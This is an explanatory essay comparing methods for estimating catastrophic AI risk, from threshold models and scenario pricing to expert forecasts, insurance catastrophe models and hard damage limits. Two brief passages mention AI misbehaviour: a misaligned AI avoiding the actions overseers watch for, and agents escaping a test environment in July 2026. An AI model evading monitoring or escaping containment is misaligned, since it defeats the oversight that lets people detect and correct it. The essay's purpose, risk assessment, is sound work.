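An analyst can model the mechanism that might produce a new event instead of fitting past ones. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses catastrophe theory, which describes how a small change in conditions can cause a sudden change in a system. For example, if someone slowly tilts a bowl with a ball in it, the ball stays inside until the tilt reaches a critical angle, and then rolls out. The tilt is the control parameter, α, and the critical angle is the threshold, α_c.

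In Perrier's model, α varies at random, and the damage Y is zero as long as α stays below α_c. Above the threshold, the system moves to a new state that determines the damage. Perrier's theorem states that for a large amount of damage y,

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is an offset that shrinks towards zero as y grows. The chance of extreme damage would then be nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. An analyst could estimate it by monitoring α, without having observed a single disaster.

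The theorem is too strong for most systems. As y grows, the chance that damage exceeds y must fall to zero, unless damage can be infinite. But if the offset also falls to zero, the right-hand side approaches the chance of crossing the threshold, which is above zero. The two sides can match in the limit only if every crossing causes infinite damage. A weaker version holds. If every crossing causes at least $10 billion of damage, the chance of exceeding any smaller amount equals the chance of a crossing.

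Perrier also works through an example called a fold, in which the offset grows with y instead of shrinking. Damage increases with the distance α goes past the threshold, so the chance of a crossing is only an upper limit on the chance of severe damage. Suppose α has a 1% chance of crossing in a year, the distance past the threshold is exponential with a mean of one unit, and each unit causes $1 billion of damage. The chance of more than $5 billion of damage that year is then 1% × e^(−5), or about 1 in 15,000.

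To use this approach, an analyst would have to measure:

- a control parameter that actually causes the change
- the value at which the system becomes unstable
- how often the parameter gets near or past that value
- the damage that follows a crossing.

Perrier suggests computing power and the strength of attacks on a model as possible control parameters, but leaves the choice open. The chance of a crossing also depends heavily on where the threshold is. If α follows a bell curve and the threshold is three standard deviations above its mean, the chance is 0.13%. If the threshold is only two above, the chance is 2.3%, or 17 times as high. Repeated training runs like those of Zhao and colleagues could help locate a threshold, but only in small models.

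### Models with stated inputs

Physicists anticipated nuclear weapons by modeling the mechanism. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 could release as much energy as thousands of tons of dynamite. Nobody could have predicted this by fitting a tail to data on chemical explosives. Frisch and Peierls correctly predicted a huge jump, but they put the critical mass, the amount needed for a chain reaction, at about 600 grams. A bare sphere needs around 50 kilograms, about eighty times as much.

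A simple model of automated AI research can likewise show which inputs matter. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/10)

If s is 80%, research goes 3.6 times as fast. At 95% it goes 6.9 times as fast, and at 99%, 9.2 times. Unlike a tail fit, the formula can describe conditions that have never occurred, and a critic can dispute a specific input. The formula can still be wrong if it omits something important, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. It also gives no probability until someone estimates how likely each value of s is.

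### Scenarios and underwriters

A model of one mechanism leaves out every other route to disaster. To find more of them, Carpenter and colleagues propose "dark speculation", which combines writing scenarios with pricing them. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Each round of their process is meant to move an event from the last group into the second:

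1. An agency writes a detailed story about one catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate its probability over a stated period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that really occur.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
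6. It writes a new story, and the process repeats.

The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. One of its scenarios describes a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium exploding at a named street corner in Atlanta, and specifies the wind's speed and direction. Insurers have to estimate their losses from the attack but not its probability, so the exercise is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' task.

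The detail makes the loss easier to estimate, but it can distort the probability. The chance of a bomb at that corner at 11:00 on one particular Tuesday is practically zero. The underwriters need to estimate the chance of any attack similar enough to cause comparable losses.

Suppose analysts use a scenario exercise to assess two independent AI events. One has a yearly chance of 0.5% and would cost $20 billion, and the other has a yearly chance of 0.1% and would cost $300 billion. The expected losses are $100 million and $300 million a year, and the chance of at least one event in five years is about 3%. A tail distribution fitted to past AI losses might miss both. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the possibility that an analyst would have thought of a scenario without the exercise. If the chance of that is 25% for each scenario, skipping the exercise means underestimating the expected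 loss by $300 million a year on average.

This calculation works only if the average loss is finite, which they assume. The tail fitted to nuclear accident costs has an infinite mean. If the costs of AI disasters had a similar tail, the total would depend on where the underwriters capped the largest loss.

The estimates are also hard to check, because most of the imagined events will never happen. Writers may favour dramatic stories or ones that resemble familiar disasters. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers helps, because the underwriters can give a vivid story a low probability. Publishing the scenarios is also risky. Attackers could copy them, and a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could avoid the actions that people are watching for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. They also warn that people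 who have done the exercise may become overconfident and underestimate the events nobody has imagined.

### Expert forecasts

In a structured expert forecast, the organiser defines the event and the deadline, collects each expert's probability estimate privately, lets the experts read one another's reasons and revise, and then combines the estimates. Some organisers give more weight to experts whose past forecasts were accurate. Experts can use information that a tail fit leaves out, such as early results from a new training method.

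The accuracy of expert forecasts is hard to establish for rare events. Suppose a panel assigns a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. That outcome has a 37% chance if the panel is right, but it still has a 5% chance if the true probability of each event is 3%. A good record on common events also doesn't guarantee good judgement about unprecedented ones. If the experts have all read the same papers, they may share blind spots that averaging their answers won't remove.

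### Catastrophe models for AI insurance

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate losses from hurricanes larger than any in their records. The models simulate thousands of storms, work out which insured buildings each one would damage, and add up the claims. The resulting "1-in-100-year loss" is a return level, but much of the information behind it comes from storm physics and a map of buildings, not past claims.

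Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to build such models for AI agents. They argue that each scenario needs a clear definition of the event, an explanation of how losses would spread, and estimates of the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250-year losses and of how much capital insurers would use up. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has a commercial interest in the idea.

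The AI equivalent of the map of buildings is a list of which companies depend on which models. Trout and colleagues report that three developers supply over 80% of the foundation models in use, the general models that other companies build their products on. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for up to $1 million each, and 3,000 of them use the same model. If a faulty update causes losses of at least $1 million at 300 of those companies, the insurer owes $300 million. The insurer can calculate this even if no such update has ever happened.

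In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could cause claims at many insurers at once.

The frequency estimate is the weak point, because insurers have too little data to tell whether such an update has a 1% or a 0.2% yearly chance. The $300 million is a 1-in-100-year loss at 1% and a 1-in-500-year loss at 0.2%. Some losses are also hard to simulate, such as those from failures that emerge when many agents interact. Trout and colleagues think at most fifty people in the world work full-time on these failures. For now, insurers often exclude large failures of model providers and limit policies to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to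 offer some cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

### A limit without a return period

If a dam's failure could kill thousands of people, engineers may design the dam to withstand the "probable maximum flood", their estimate of the largest flood physically possible at the site. They calculate this flood from weather and the landscape, and don't give it a return period.

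Engineers start with the heaviest storms on record in the region, including storms that missed the river, and scale up each one to the greatest amount of moisture the air could have held. Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain from air containing 50 mm of water, and the air at that place and season can contain up to 70 mm. The scaled storm drops 300 × 70/50 = 420 mm. They then place the worst scaled storm over the river's basin, usually assume the ground is already wet, and use a model of the basin to convert the rain into a flood.

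The probable maximum flood gives engineers a limit based on physical reasoning. A limit fitted to past observations can be much too low. The 2021 heatwave exceeded one by about 4 °C. But the probable maximum flood is still an estimate, and a larger flood may be possible. It depends on which storms people happened to record, and engineers can disagree about which storms and assumptions to use. It also changes with the climate. Air can hold about 7% more water for each degree of warming, so two degrees would raise the 420 mm to about 480 mm. The estimate comes without a probability, so engineers can't weigh the cost of a higher dam against the reduction in risk.

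Developers can set a similar limit for some safeguard failures. An agent that can spend money only from an account containing $50,000 can't spend more than that, however badly it behaves. The limit fails if the agent gains other access, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test environment in July 2026. A comparable limit on capability jumps is harder to find. The supply of chips limits how much computing power a developer can use, but no known law converts computing power into a maximum ECI score.

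### Choosing a method

An analyst can start at the top of this checklist and use the first row that fits. If a risk has both familiar and unprecedented causes, each needs its own row.

| What the analyst has | Method | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Many comparable events, under conditions that should continue | Tail fit | How often will this fixed model fail on ordinary queries? |
| Many comparable events, and a known cause of change with a predictable future | Changing tail model | How will its failure rate change as a planned group of new customers joins? |
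| Too little data for reliable odds, but an enforceable limit on the damage | Bound | What is the most an agent could spend from a capped account? |
| A plausible mechanism with no precedent and no reliable limit | Scenario, with its probability labelled as a judgement | What if automated research triples the pace of AI progress? |
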